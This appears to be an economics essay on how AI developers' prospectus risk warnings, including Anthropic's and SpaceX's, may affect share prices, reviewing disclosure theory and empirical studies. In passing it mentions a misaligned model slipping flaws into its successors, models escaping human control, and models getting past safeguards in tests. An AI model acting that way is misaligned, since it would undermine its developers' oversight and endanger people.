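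The State of AI also argued that a warning carries legal risk once directors have to sign it in a filing with the SEC, though that risk comes mostly from understating a danger. Buyers can sue if a prospectus hides a danger, but it would be very hard for them to win by arguing that a company had exaggerated one. Signing therefore adds credibility to Anthropic's statements about past incidents and current capabilities, which investors can prove false, but very little to the phrase about existential risk.

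Anthropic's first annual report, due in early 2027, should provide better evidence of why it discloses these risks. By then the company will have new models and test results. If it updates its statements about weapons, incidents and the measurement of alignment to match them, managers are probably using the risk factors to inform investors. If it repeats the old text while its safety reports change, managers are more likely seeking legal protection.

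## What economic theory predicts about price

Whatever Anthropic's reasons for warning investors, the effect on its share price depends on what they believed before they read the warning. An invented developer makes this easier to work out. It pays its owners cash *C* at a rate of $40 billion a year, and these payments grow at a rate *g* of 5%. Investors require a return *r* of 9%. Each year there is a probability *p* that a catastrophe ruins the company and leaves shareholders with nothing. The value of the company is

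$$V=\frac{C}{r-g+p}$$

The formula is exact if cash arrives continuously and the rates never change. If *p* is zero, the company is worth $40 billion divided by 0.04, or $1 trillion. If investors come to believe that *p* is 1%, the value drops to $800 billion.

A 1% annual risk of catastrophe lowers a growing company's value by a fifth, because the company would receive most of its cash far in the future and has only about a 74% chance of lasting 30 years. The same risk would reduce the value of a company growing at 2% by only an eighth. Catastrophic risk should therefore matter more to the owners of an AI developer than to those of a slow-growing utility.

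### Why managers might reveal a danger

Suppose that managers know *p*, while investors consider 0%, 1% and 2% equally likely. Those values would make the company worth $1,000 billion, $800 billion and $667 billion respectively. If every company kept quiet, investors would pay the average, $822 billion. Managers who know that *p* is zero can get a higher price by proving it, so they disclose. Investors then infer that *p* is 1% or 2% at any silent company and pay only $733 billion for it. Managers who know that *p* is 1% therefore do better by disclosing too. Only the most dangerous companies stay silent, so investors can infer that *p* is 2% at any company that doesn't disclose.

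Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students who decide whether to reveal their grades. Unravelling requires that managers care about the current price, that disclosure is free and truthful, and that investors know managers have the information. A developer's test results could nearly meet the truthfulness condition, because outsiders can check them. A general statement that AI may threaten humanity does not meet it, because both safe and dangerous companies can make that statement.

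### Why they might keep quiet

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost. A developer that publishes a dangerous test result may help its rivals or give accident victims evidence against it. Managers then disclose only if the company's value is above a threshold *T*, which satisfies

$$T-c=E[V\mid V\le T]$$

where *c* is the cost of disclosure. The left side is what a company at the threshold is worth after it pays to disclose, and the right side is what investors pay for a silent company. If possible values are spread evenly between $667 billion and $1,000 billion and disclosure costs $10 billion, the threshold is about $687 billion. Only the most dangerous 6% of companies stay silent, those with *p* above roughly 1.8%. A modest cost therefore does little to protect companies in general, but it protects exactly the ones that investors would most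 like to know about.

Ronald Dye offered another explanation in 1985. Investors may not know whether managers have measured the danger, and managers who haven't cannot prove it. If the three values of *p* are again equally likely, and there is a 50% chance that managers know nothing, a silent company is either ignorant or hiding a *p* of 2%. Investors pay $783 billion for it, which is $117 billion more than the dangerous company is worth. Ignorant companies bear the cost, because they are worth $822 billion on average but sell for $783 billion.

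If there is only a 10% chance that a company does not know its own risk, the price of a silent company drops to about $706 billion, and a company that hides the danger gains just $39 billion. State laws that make developers assess catastrophic risk could have this effect even when the assessments are confidential, because investors know that the assessments exist.

In *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter applied Dye's reasoning to the variability of a company's cash flow. Managers who know this risk disclose it when it is low and withhold it when it is high. When managers must also pay to measure the risk, requiring disclosure may not increase disclosure.

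Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that these models could not explain how often managers volunteer bad news by publishing unfavorable forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for candor, or they may fear lawsuits. Marinovic and Varas (2016) built a model around the fear of lawsuits and used the drug maker GSK as an example. GSK's share price fell sharply after outside researchers published a study of its diabetes drug Avandia. The company had concealed two earlier internal studies. In the model, if courts punish concealment severely enough, managers reveal bad news promptly, so silence becomes a good sign.

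Investors who noticed how little SpaceX disclosed about bioweapons in its prospectus could therefore draw opposite conclusions. Under Dye's theory, they should suspect that the company either had not measured the danger or did not like the result. But they could take some comfort from the silence under the litigation theory, because buyers can sue over a material omission.

### Bad news about risk and relief from uncertainty

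A warning can tell investors that the danger is larger than they thought, and it can also leave them less unsure about how large it is. A model published by Heinle and Smith in 2017, which Smith (2026), in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 2*, sets out, separates these effects. The starting price is

$$P=\mu-a\,E[V_c]-U$$

Here *μ* is the expected cash flow, *a* is investors' aversion to risk, and *V_c* is the variance of the cash flow, a measure of how widely it could vary. Investors do not know the variance, so they use its expected value. *U* is an extra discount for not knowing it, because extreme losses are more likely when the variance could be low or high than when it is known to equal its expected value.

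The company then releases an imperfect but truthful signal about the variance. If the signal indicates more risk than investors expected, the second term grows and the price falls. If it indicates less, the price rises. These surprises cancel out on average, because investors who reason correctly are not systematically wrong. But the signal also tends to shrink *U*, so risk disclosure raises the price on average, even though an alarming disclosure can lower it. In the model, bad news also hurts the price by leaving investors more uncertain than good news does.

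In the running example, suppose that a candid account of the danger reduces the required return from 9% to 8.8%. The effect on value depends on the danger that investors believed in beforehand:

| Believed *p* before | Believed *p* after | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $1,000 billion | $833 billion |
| 1% | 1% | $800 billion | $833 billion |
| 2% | 1% | $667 billion | $833 billion |

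Every row assumes the same disclosure. Investors who had ignored the danger lower their valuation of the company by a sixth, those who already believed in the danger raise theirs by 4%, and those who had feared worse raise theirs by a quarter. Because *r* and *p* enter the formula in the same way, disclosure raises the price whenever the required return falls by more than investors' estimate of the danger rises. A fall of 0.2 points in *r* can offset a rise of 0.2 points in *p*, but not a rise of a full point.

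The fall in *r* is the less certain of the two changes. Heinle and Smith assume that investors' risk aversion does not depend on their wealth, and that cash flows would follow a bell curve if investors knew the variance. In a large economy, only information about risks that investors cannot diversify away changes the required return. A report about a flaw in one developer's billing system would not change it, but a report about whether advanced models can escape human control might, and could also change the required return on other developers' shares.

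Removing uncertainty can also lower a price. Heinle, Smith and Verrecchia (2018), in *Risk-Factor Disclosure and Asset Prices*, assumed that investors do not know how strongly a company's cash flow responds to some outside factor. If the factor tends to turn out well, a strong response brings higher average cash flow as well as wider swings. Uncertainty about the response then leaves open a small chance of enormous gains, which investors like, so a disclosure that reveals the response can make the shares less attractive. By the same logic, disclosure should raise the price when the factor mostly brings losses. AI developers are exposed to both an AI boom and an AI disaster, so the model does not give a general prediction of whether disclosure would raise or lower their share prices.

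Uncertainty about *p* can similarly raise the price in the running example. Suppose investors think *p* is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The company is worth $889 billion in the first case and $727 billion in the second, for an average of $808 billion. That is $8 billion more than it would be worth if they knew *p* was exactly 1%, because the extra years of cash in the safer case outweigh the years lost in the more dangerous one. Certainty would therefore lower the price unless it also cut the required return by about 0.05 percentage points.

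The effect of a disclosure on price also depends on when it is made and how hard it is to understand. In the standard model, a developer's promise to publish better safety reports next year does not raise its share price today, because the promise changes when investors learn about the danger but not what the company will pay them. This no longer holds if some investors must sell soon, since they will worry about how the price reacts to the next report. If a disclosure is expensive to understand, the price reflects it only partly, because otherwise nobody could earn back the cost of studying it. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors may be an example.

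The theories also disagree about which companies disclose. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter predict that managers will hide high risk, while Heinle and Smith found that companies disclose more when their risk is higher than expected. So a long warning is ambiguous evidence about how dangerous a company is.

### Losses that shareholders do not bear

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a catastrophe that does $2 trillion of damage and one that does $50 trillion have the same effect on the value of the company's shares if both would bankrupt it.

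This can make it profitable for a company to take more dangerous risks. Suppose the developer could release models sooner by testing them less, which would raise growth from 5% to 6.5% and *p* from zero to 1%. Its value would rise from $1 trillion to about $1.14 trillion. If a catastrophe would also do $10 trillion of damage that the company could not pay for, the rest of society would bear an expected loss of $100 billion a year. Announcing the new policy honestly would raise the share price. Shareholders gain from any decision that adds more to growth than to the chance of ruin, regardless of how many people it endangers.

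Diversified owners have reason to object to the faster releases. A pension fund might hold $10 billion in the developer and $490 billion in other companies' shares. The faster releases would add about $1.4 billion to the value of its shares in the developer. But if the catastrophe would permanently destroy a tenth of the value of the other companies, the releases would also put $49 billion of the fund's other holdings at a 1% yearly risk of being wiped out. If those companies have the same growth and required return as the developer, that risk lowers the value of the $49 billion by a fifth, so the fund loses $9.8 billion, seven times what it gains.

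But the fund cannot escape this loss by selling the developer's shares, so the loss does not directly reduce what it would pay for them. The loss does give the fund a reason to vote for more testing or lobby for regulation. Votes will achieve little where founders control the company, as at SpaceX, and every fund would rather leave the lobbying to others. The price reflects the wider damage only through *r*, because investors demand a higher return on a share that becomes worthless just when their other investments are doing badly.

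### Disasters that people survive

The economist Robert Barro used this idea in 2006 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe government bonds. He argued that investors fear rare economic disasters on the scale of the world wars and the Great Depression, when shares do very badly and people are poorer, so they value each dollar more.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption. Under a common assumption about risk aversion (a coefficient of two), an extra dollar is worth four times as much in the disaster as in normal times. Investors will therefore pay more for a bond that still pays out in the disaster, which lowers the safe interest rate by about three percentage points. A share that the disaster wipes out must return about four points more than the bond in years without a disaster. One point makes up for the average loss, and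 the other three compensate investors for losing money when they need it most.

For the invented developer, these effects partly cancel. If the safe rate falls by three points and the extra return is four points, the discount rate rises by one point and the company is worth $800 billion, as before. But if something else keeps the safe rate unchanged, the discount rate rises by four points and the value falls to $500 billion. An investor therefore cannot work out the cost of a disaster from the developer's prospects alone.

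One objection to Barro's approach is that it is hard to test. An economist can usually find a probability and severity of disaster that fit observed prices, and decades without a disaster would do little to disprove those estimates. The approach also depends on bonds continuing to pay during a disaster, but governments have often defaulted on their debts or inflated them away after wars.

If the disaster is mass unemployment, AI companies may prosper while most people suffer. Shares in those companies would then work like insurance, and investors might accept a *lower* return on them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) cites Chen (2026), which gives this kind of hedging as one reason AI progress might raise share prices.

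### Extinction and interest rates

After extinction, no asset is of use to anyone. Andrews and Farboodi show what this implies for two assets that pay out on the same future date. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives until then, and let *A* and *B* be what the assets would be worth today if survival were certain. Then

$$\frac{P_A}{P_B}=\frac{sA}{sB}=\frac{A}{B}$$

An investor who expects extinction has no reason to swap a payment from Anthropic for one from a supermarket on the same date, because extinction would end both. The same is true of an investor who expects a future so abundant that money has no use, a possibility OpenAI once raised with its own investors. The high price of Anthropic's shares compared with other shares is therefore poor evidence that investors dismiss the danger of extinction.

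Payments on different dates do not lose value equally, because *s* is smaller for later ones. People who doubt that they will be alive in 30 years have less reason to save for that time, so borrowers must offer more interest to persuade them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed looking for beliefs about AI in long-term interest rates after inflation. Their simplest version uses the Ramsey rule:

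$$r_f=\delta+\frac{g_c}{\sigma}$$

Here *r_f* is the safe real interest rate, *δ* is impatience, including the chance of not being alive to spend the money, *g_c* is growth in consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With *δ* at 1%, *σ* at 1 and growth of 1%, the rate is 2%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 3%. If AI instead raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%, because people who expect to be rich have little reason to save. High rates could therefore reflect expectations of either rapid growth or extinction.

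Chow and colleagues cite studies of individuals as evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives and increased savings, and Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the mechanism, but a personal diagnosis is far more concrete than a debated forecast about AI.

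In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Critics doubt that interest rates would reveal whether investors expect extinction. A few investors who expect it cannot move the world's interest rates by spending their savings, because tens of millions of people would have to save less. They also can't collect on a bet that pays after everyone is dead. People may also plan mainly for futures in which they survive, since their plans matter only in those.

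The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues had already acknowledged that if AI keeps producing desirable new goods, people may still value extra money when they are rich, so growth need not raise rates. Greater uncertainty can also lower rates by leading people to save more as a precaution.

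*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts higher interest rates for a different reason. If the wealthy will control most AI labor, people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which pushes rates up. A second paper by Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion, with the safe rate, according to Blockworks, falling to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

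Andrews and Farboodi studied interest rates around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The Ramsey rule predicts that yields would rise if investors took the releases as news of faster growth or greater danger. Under a simple model, the average release would mean either that investors expected annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or that they saw the yearly chance of an extreme outcome as about 0.1 percentage points lower.

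The second reading cannot be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that pay on the same date changed in price relative to each other, which a change in the odds of extinction alone would not cause. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other possibilities, including wealthy AI investors putting their gains into safe bonds and investors expecting AI to improve the government's finances. Thirty releases is a small sample. The results for the 17 releases held up in many checks, but they lost statistical significance in one of the stricter tests over the longer window, and in some cases when the researchers dropped two or three dates. Bond yields seem to respond to AI news, but economists do not yet know how to translate the response into a probability of catastrophe.

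### Danger as a sign of capability

A warning that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is also evidence that the model is good at biology. Suppose investors respond by raising *p* from zero to 1% and expected growth from 5% to 6%. The developer is still worth $1 trillion. If they expect growth above 6%, the warning increases the share price.

Weaker developers would then want to sound dangerous too. A developer that threatens nobody, and whose cash flow is also $40 billion a year but grows at only 4%, is worth $800 billion. If investors treated every warning as proof of capability, it could add $200 billion to its value by copying the stronger company's prospectus. Investors should therefore ignore warnings that any developer could write, such as a sentence about existential risk. Economists who study signalling, starting with Michael Spence in the 1970s, have shown that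 a signal is informative only if it is harder for weaker senders to send. Results that outside testers have confirmed meet this condition, because a weak model would fail the tests.

Capable developers also have a reason not to sound too dangerous. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a company can prompt another party to do something that harms the company. In some outcomes, the company discloses only moderately good news. For an AI developer, the other party could be a government that restricts its strongest models, so the most capable company might prefer to appear impressive but manageable.

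If a company's share price does not move after a warning, investors may have ignored the warning, or their fear of ruin and hope of growth may have cancelled out. The company's bonds could help distinguish these explanations. Bondholders receive fixed payments, so they gain little from faster growth but could lose heavily if the company fails. If the company's bonds fell relative to government bonds while its shares held steady, investors probably took the danger seriously. This comparison would not detect fear of extinction, because extinction would make government bonds worthless too.

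## Studies of mandatory risk warnings and share prices

Economic theory does not settle whether a risk warning raises or lowers a company's share price, so researchers have studied the question empirically. Their main opportunity came on December 1, 2005, when an SEC rule took effect that extended the requirement to disclose risk factors from securities offerings to annual and quarterly reports.

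A rule that applies to nearly every company at once is hard to evaluate. Suppose the average share price rose 5% in the year before the rule and 12% in the year after. The rule may have contributed, but so may lower interest rates or higher profits. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing companies that had to comply with similar ones that did not. But the SEC exempted few companies, mainly small ones, whose shares behave differently from large companies' shares. Some companies had also discussed their risks voluntarily elsewhere in their annual reports, so the rule changed less for them.

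Most researchers have therefore compared what companies wrote under the rule, asking how investors responded to those that wrote more, or in more detail, than expected given their circumstances. This is easier to test, but managers often write more because the business has become riskier. If a company's shares fall after a long warning, they might have fallen anyway once investors learned of the danger some other way.

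### Longer warnings and perceived risk

According to *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (Lyle, Riedl and Siano, 2021), the initial evidence came from Campbell and colleagues (2014). They studied 9,076 annual reports from the first years of the rule and counted how often each risk factor section used any of more than 300 words related to debt, lawsuits, taxes, the wider economy or the company's own operations. The average section had 4,902 words and made up about 11% of the report.

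In the new sections, companies with more debt devoted more of their text to financial risk, and companies whose shares moved strongly with the market devoted more to economy-wide risks. The text therefore varied with companies' circumstances, although critics had predicted that it would be boilerplate.

To find out whether investors learned anything from the text, Campbell and colleagues estimated equations of this kind:

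$$\beta_{after}=a+b\,\ln(\text{risk words})+c\,\beta_{before}+\text{other factors}$$

Here *β* is the share's sensitivity to the market in the year before or after the filing. The other factors include the company's size, debt and past volatility, and the length of the rest of the report. Since the equation allows for these, *b* measures the association with an *unexpected* amount of risk text. Similar equations covered volatility, the abnormal return in the three days around the filing, and the bid-ask spread, which is the gap between dealers' selling and buying prices for a share.

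The table compares a company at the 75th percentile of risk disclosure with one at the 25th. The estimates imply that the first used about two and a half times as many risk words.

| Outcome | Difference at the company with more risk text |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the market over the next year | 2.5% higher |
| Volatility over the next year | 1.9% higher |
| Bid-ask spread over the next year | 2.7% lower |
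| Abnormal return around the filing | 0.68 percentage points lower |

These effects are statistically clear but small. The hypothetical $1 trillion developer, whose investors require a 9% return and expect 5% growth, would lose 0.68% of its value if they raised their estimate of the yearly chance of ruin from zero to just under 0.03%.

Campbell and colleagues think the price fell because investors considered the companies riskier, not because they expected lower profits. The result held after they controlled for earnings surprises and changes in analysts' forecasts. But analysts do not immediately allow for every danger, so investors may also have expected lower profits. Filzen (2011) raised this possibility in *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*.

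Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences about risk in the whole annual report, using years before and after the rule, and measured how the count changed from year to year. When a company added such sentences, its shares became more volatile, investors traded them more, and analysts' revised forecasts differed more from one another. Kravet and Muslu illustrate this with the game publisher Take-Two, which warned in its annual report that it might lose key staff at the studio behind *Grand Theft Auto*. The typical daily movement in its shares rose from 2.6% in the 60 days before the filing to 3.1% in the 60 days after.

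This result was unexpected because investors usually become less uncertain when a company publishes information. It was weaker, however, for changes in risk disclosure that set a company apart from others in its industry. Some of the extra volatility may therefore have come from events that hit a whole industry and led all its companies to write more about risk. Kravet and Muslu saw the weaker result as support for critics who think individual companies' warnings are mostly boilerplate.

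### Quarterly updates

Quarterly reports provide a cleaner test than annual reports, whose risk sections mostly repeat the previous year's text. In a quarterly report, companies need only describe material changes to their risk factors, so any update should contain new information.

Filzen studied 7,212 quarterly reports from 2006 to 2009. Around the filing, companies that updated their risk factors had abnormal returns 0.43 percentage points lower than companies that did not. The updates were nearly always bad news. In a random sample of 200 reports, 81 contained an update, and only two of those removed a risk.

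Companies that updated their risk warnings were also more likely to report unexpectedly poor earnings in the next quarter and at the end of that financial year, though Filzen found no such effect a year later. In the version published in 2015, Filzen concluded that the SEC had succeeded in getting companies to disclose bad news promptly.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The study shows that updates came before bad results, but it cannot show when managers first knew of the problem or whether they would have disclosed it without the rule. The sample also covers the financial crisis, when unusually many risks were turning into losses. Filzen expected share prices to react more strongly at companies that outsiders knew little about, such as those with few analysts, but found only weak support for this. The study also found weak evidence that companies with updates were more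 likely to report unexpectedly *good* earnings later, so some updates may have come from companies whose prospects had become more uncertain in both directions.

### A decline after the financial crisis

Later evidence suggests that risk factors have become less informative to investors. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant*, found that the prices of shares, options and bonds all reacted to unexpected risk disclosures in reports from 2006 to 2008, but reacted much less to those in reports from 2009 to 2014.

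Beatty and colleagues traced the decline to warnings that were new in the current year, rather than to old ones that companies kept repeating and investors had already read. The new warnings had also become less closely related to a company's later risk of bankruptcy, as measured by a standard accounting score. If investors had merely stopped reading carefully, the warnings would still have predicted bankruptcy risk as well as before. The text itself seems to have become less informative, perhaps because companies were writing more of it with lawsuits in mind.

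The earlier period may also have been exceptional. Companies were disclosing years of accumulated risks for the first time, and the crisis then made many of those risks important. A bank's warning about mortgages was much more useful to a reader in early 2008 than a similar warning would have been in 2013. Because the rule was new while the crisis was developing, the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

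The results from the first years of the rule therefore probably overstate how much investors learn from an AI developer's typical annual report. They may be a better guide to how much investors learn from a company's first warning about a danger that soon becomes real.

### More risk but smaller information gaps

Two of Campbell and colleagues' results appear to conflict. More risk text was associated with both higher perceived risk, which should make investors warier, and narrower bid-ask spreads, which usually indicate that investors are trading on more equal terms.

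Disclosing a risk can make a company look riskier and also make ordinary investors less likely to trade against someone better informed. For example, a dealer might buy a share at $99.66 and sell it at $100.34, a spread of 0.68%, which was the average in the study. If a few hedge funds learn that an AI developer's newest model has failed a safety test, they can sell to the dealer at $99.66, and the dealer loses money when the news comes out. Dealers who fear such trades widen the spread to protect themselves. If the developer publishes the result, the price may drop to $95, but the hedge funds no longer know more than everyone else, so the dealer can safely narrow the spread.

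The narrowing was very small, since a 2.7% reduction would take the average bid-ask spread from 0.68% of the share price to about 0.66%. Campbell and colleagues found it only after controlling for how risky the company looked after the filing. Riskier shares tend to have wider spreads, so the total effect of a warning could be a smaller narrowing or even a widening.

Lyle and colleagues use option prices to separate risk from uncertainty about risk more directly. Investors buy options partly to protect themselves against large swings in a share price. Researchers can calculate from an option's price how much the share would have to vary for this protection to be worth its cost. On average, shares vary less than this. The difference is called the variance risk premium, and it resembles the amount by which an insurance premium exceeds the expected claims. Option traders demand a larger variance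 risk premium when they are unsure how volatile a share will be. Researchers can therefore use it to test Heinle and Smith's prediction that risk disclosure shrinks the discount investors apply when they don't know how risky a company is.

Lyle and colleagues started with 33,797 annual reports from 2006 to 2019. SEC rules require a heading for each risk factor, so the researchers wrote software to compare each year's headings with the previous year's and count the additions and removals. They then matched companies that had made many changes with companies that had made few but were similar in industry, size, profitability, past volatility and other respects. A typical report had 32 risk factors. The fifth of companies with the most changes added or removed nearly 16 on average, while the fifth with the fewest added or removed fewer than one.

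Option prices implied a variance about 58% higher than the variance that followed at companies that made few changes to their list of risks, and about 51% higher at companies that made many. Changes in the length of the risk section had no clear relationship with this premium. These results suggest that studies based on word counts miss part of what investors learn.

In a 2022 summary of the study, Lyle, Riedl and Siano also write that adding and removing risks each had the effect, and that it was strongest for risks that moved furthest up or down the list. This makes sense if companies put their most important risks first and investors notice the order. For example, if Anthropic moved loss of control from the middle of its list to the top, investors could learn something even if the wording stayed the same.

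The matching makes it less likely that another difference between the companies explains the result, but cannot rule this out. Managers who revise their risk factors carefully may also communicate better in meetings and on earnings calls, which would reduce uncertainty too. Lyle and colleagues did not test whether less uncertainty led to a lower cost of capital, because the theory gives no clear prediction.

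Lenders may benefit more clearly than shareholders. Chiu, Guan and Kim (2017), in *The Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures on the Pricing of Credit Default Swaps*, found that the price of these swaps, which insure lenders against a company's default, fell significantly after companies began to include risk factors in their reports. They reason that lenders charge extra when they cannot see how close a company is to default, and that the disclosures reduced this charge. This is some of the best evidence that disclosing risks can make financing cheaper. But it depends partly on comparing prices before and after the disclosure rule, and those prices also change with the economy.

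Koelbl, Laschinger and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the risk perception of investors using machine learning*, sorted the risk factors disclosed by US property investment companies into topics and found that disclosing most of these topics was associated with lower volatility. Property investors already understand many of the industry's risks, such as tenants leaving or interest rates rising, so disclosure may mostly help them judge how exposed a particular company is. A warning about an unfamiliar danger may instead alert them to it for the first time. As with the property risks, investors have heard of catastrophic AI risk many times, but they have never seen it happen, so they know little about how much exposure differs between companies.

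### Specific and boilerplate text

Remington Arms, a gun maker, warned in its annual report for 2009 that risks it did not know about might harm its business. The possibilities it mentioned included the weather and "other Acts of God". Investors could learn almost nothing from this warning, because any company that keeps goods in a warehouse could give it.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) tested whether investors respond more to specific risk disclosures. Their software counted the names, dates, amounts and other specific details in each risk section relative to its length. As Lyle and colleagues report, the market reacted more strongly when companies described their risk factors more specifically. Hope and colleagues also found that specific disclosures helped analysts judge a company's risk.

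A stronger reaction to a disclosure can move the share price up or down. Suppose one AI developer reports that its latest model got past the safeguards in three of 40 tests, and another reports that outside auditors found no such failure in 400 tests. Shares in the first company fall 3% and shares in the second rise 3%. Two other developers write only that their models may behave unexpectedly, and their shares move by 0.2%, one up and one down. The specific reports moved prices 15 times as much, but the average change in each pair is zero. Specific disclosure makes the price better reflect what the company knows, which helps the company if the facts are better than investors had assumed and hurts it if they are worse.

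Managers with bad news therefore have a reason to stay vague, so studies of specific warnings overrepresent companies that were willing to be specific. The same detail might have had a different effect on the share prices of companies that stayed vague.

Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers decide who reads which text. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments that varied how specific the disclosures were and whether they focused on the causes of a risk or its consequences. Specific details made people more willing to invest only when the text was about causes, because the danger then seemed like something they could find out about.

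Anthropic's prospectus describes a consequence when it refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a cause when it explains how a misaligned model could introduce flaws into its successors. The passages about the cause are alarming, but they might reassure some investors by making the risk feel knowable, even if those investors still don't know how large it is. However, people in an experiment read a short text, while investors in Anthropic had 93 pages of risk factors and a great deal of news coverage.

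### Warnings about cyberattacks

Of the risks covered in this research, cyberattacks are the closest parallel to AI misuse. Hostile people cause them, a single flaw can affect many companies, and outsiders can rarely inspect a company's defenses. Companies also began writing about them in detail only recently, particularly after SEC guidance in 2011.

Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, used these warnings to measure how exposed each US-listed company was. They proceeded as follows:

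1. They extracted the passages on cyber risk from the risk factors that companies filed between 2007 and 2018.
2. They identified companies that had suffered a major cyberattack, and collected what these companies had written beforehand.
3. They scored every other company by how closely its wording resembled the earlier wording of the victims. The idea is that companies with similar weaknesses describe them in similar terms.

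The score passed several checks. It was highest in industries that depend on information technology, and companies with high scores were more likely to buy cyber insurance. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a 93% higher probability of a later attack, so companies' warnings contained information about attacks that had not yet happened.

Florackis and colleagues then tested whether investors cared about cyber risk. Buying shares in the most exposed companies and betting against the least exposed earned up to 8.3% a year. This suggests that investors did care, because people who dislike a risk pay less for the shares and so earn more in the years when nothing goes wrong. In support of this reading, the exposed shares did badly on days when people searched online for information about cyber risk more than usual. They also fell after the December 2020 disclosure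 that hackers had attacked SolarWinds, a software company, and reached many of its customers through it.

The return is suspiciously large, however. If investors demanded an extra 8.3 percentage points to hold shares in the hypothetical $1 trillion developer, its value would drop to about $325 billion. Few cyberattacks threaten close to that much damage. Some of the return may be luck, since exposed companies could have done better than investors expected for reasons unrelated to cyber risk. Florackis and colleagues checked that particular industries and companies with high research spending did not drive the result, but 12 years is a short time to measure average returns.

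Other researchers, who built a measure from filings in a different way, estimated an overall return of 6.9% a year. The return was 11.9% before November 2020, when Florackis and colleagues first made their findings public, so it was evidently much lower afterwards. Investors who read the research may have bid up the prices of exposed shares, or the early returns may have been unusually good. These researchers could draw no firm conclusion from the SolarWinds attack.

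Liu and Makridis, in *Do Financial Markets Understand Cybersecurity*, measured companies' exposure directly rather than from their filings, by imitating a technique that hackers use to scan networks for weak points. Companies with more weak points later suffered more breaches, but their shares earned 0.33 percentage points a month less than others (about 4 points a year), which is the opposite of the result from filings.

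The two results can both be right. If a company's filing makes its exposure clear, investors can pay less for the shares and earn a higher return later, but if they do not notice the exposure, they pay too much and earn a lower return as the breaches and costs emerge. The studies may also have measured different risks, since a manager writing about hackers may be thinking of attacks that no scan of the network would predict. SpaceX wrote much less than Anthropic about the misuse of its models. If the first explanation is right and the models are similarly dangerous, buyers of SpaceX shares are more likely to have overpaid than buyers of Anthropic shares.

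### Warnings in share offerings

Researchers have studied the risk factors in prospectuses for longer than those in annual reports. They mostly examine underpricing, the gap between the offer price and the higher price at the end of the first trading day. Banks often set a low offer price when a company is hard to value, because investors who know little about it would otherwise not buy.

Arnold, Fishe and North measured the number of risk factors in prospectuses and the length of the risk factor section. In a 2007 version of work they published in 2010, they found that the section was related to both underpricing and long-term returns, according to Filzen's review. If the offer price and first day of trading had fully reflected the warnings, the warnings should not have helped to predict later returns, except as compensation for risk. Unless that exception explains the result, either investors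 misjudged what they read or the companies left some risks out.

Several other studies also found that longer risk sections go with more underpricing, but Hanley and Hoberg (2008) found less underpricing at companies with relatively long risk sections. In a version published in 2010, they divided each prospectus into standard text, which resembled other recent prospectuses, and informative text, which did not. Informative text went with less underpricing and standard text with more. A careful investigation before the offering gives the company more to write and also helps its banks set an accurate price. Studies that measure only length may get different results because the mix of the two kinds of text varies from sample to sample.

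In a study of retail and technology offerings during the internet bubble, Abdou and Dicle (2007) also found that only some risk factors affected the price. Balakrishnan and Bartov (2008) counted words connected with business fundamentals, such as earnings and sales, in the risk sections of prospectuses. Companies that used more of these words had lower earnings later. Analysts lowered their forecasts for these companies, but not by enough.

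Underpricing costs the company money, but it does not mean that the company is worth less. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares, so each percentage point of first-day gain gave the buyers about $0.8 billion that the company might otherwise have raised. If vague warnings had added five points to the gain, they would have cost Anthropic about $4 billion without changing the share price at the end of the first day. The actual gain was 17%, close to the average of about 19% for US offerings since 1980. Anthropic's unusually long and alarming risk section therefore did not produce unusual underpricing, though a single offering is very weak evidence, and the banks may have had other reasons for the price they set.

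### How far the results apply to catastrophe

The companies in these studies were mostly warning about debt, competition, lawsuits, taxes and recessions, and researchers usually measured modest differences in the amount of text. The method gives a word about extinction the same weight as a word about office leases, so the estimates don't measure the danger of an AI catastrophe and give absurd results when applied to one. Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, and leaving out a 30-word sentence about existential risk would have shortened them by 0.04%. Campbell and colleagues' estimate would then imply a share price about 0.0003% higher, worth roughly $5 million to a company valued at $1.5 trillion. The same estimate implies that the shares of a company with a risk section as long as Anthropic's would fall by about 2% more than those of a company with a section of average length, a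 difference of nearly $30 billion at that valuation.

Anthropic's warnings were also familiar, while most of the effects in this research come from new information. Beatty and colleagues found that the market's response to risk disclosures depended on new warnings, and Lyle and colleagues found that changes to the list of risks reduced uncertainty. The research therefore gives more reason to expect a reaction when a developer discloses a new, specific danger, such as a failed test of its safeguards, than when it repeats that AI might threaten humanity.

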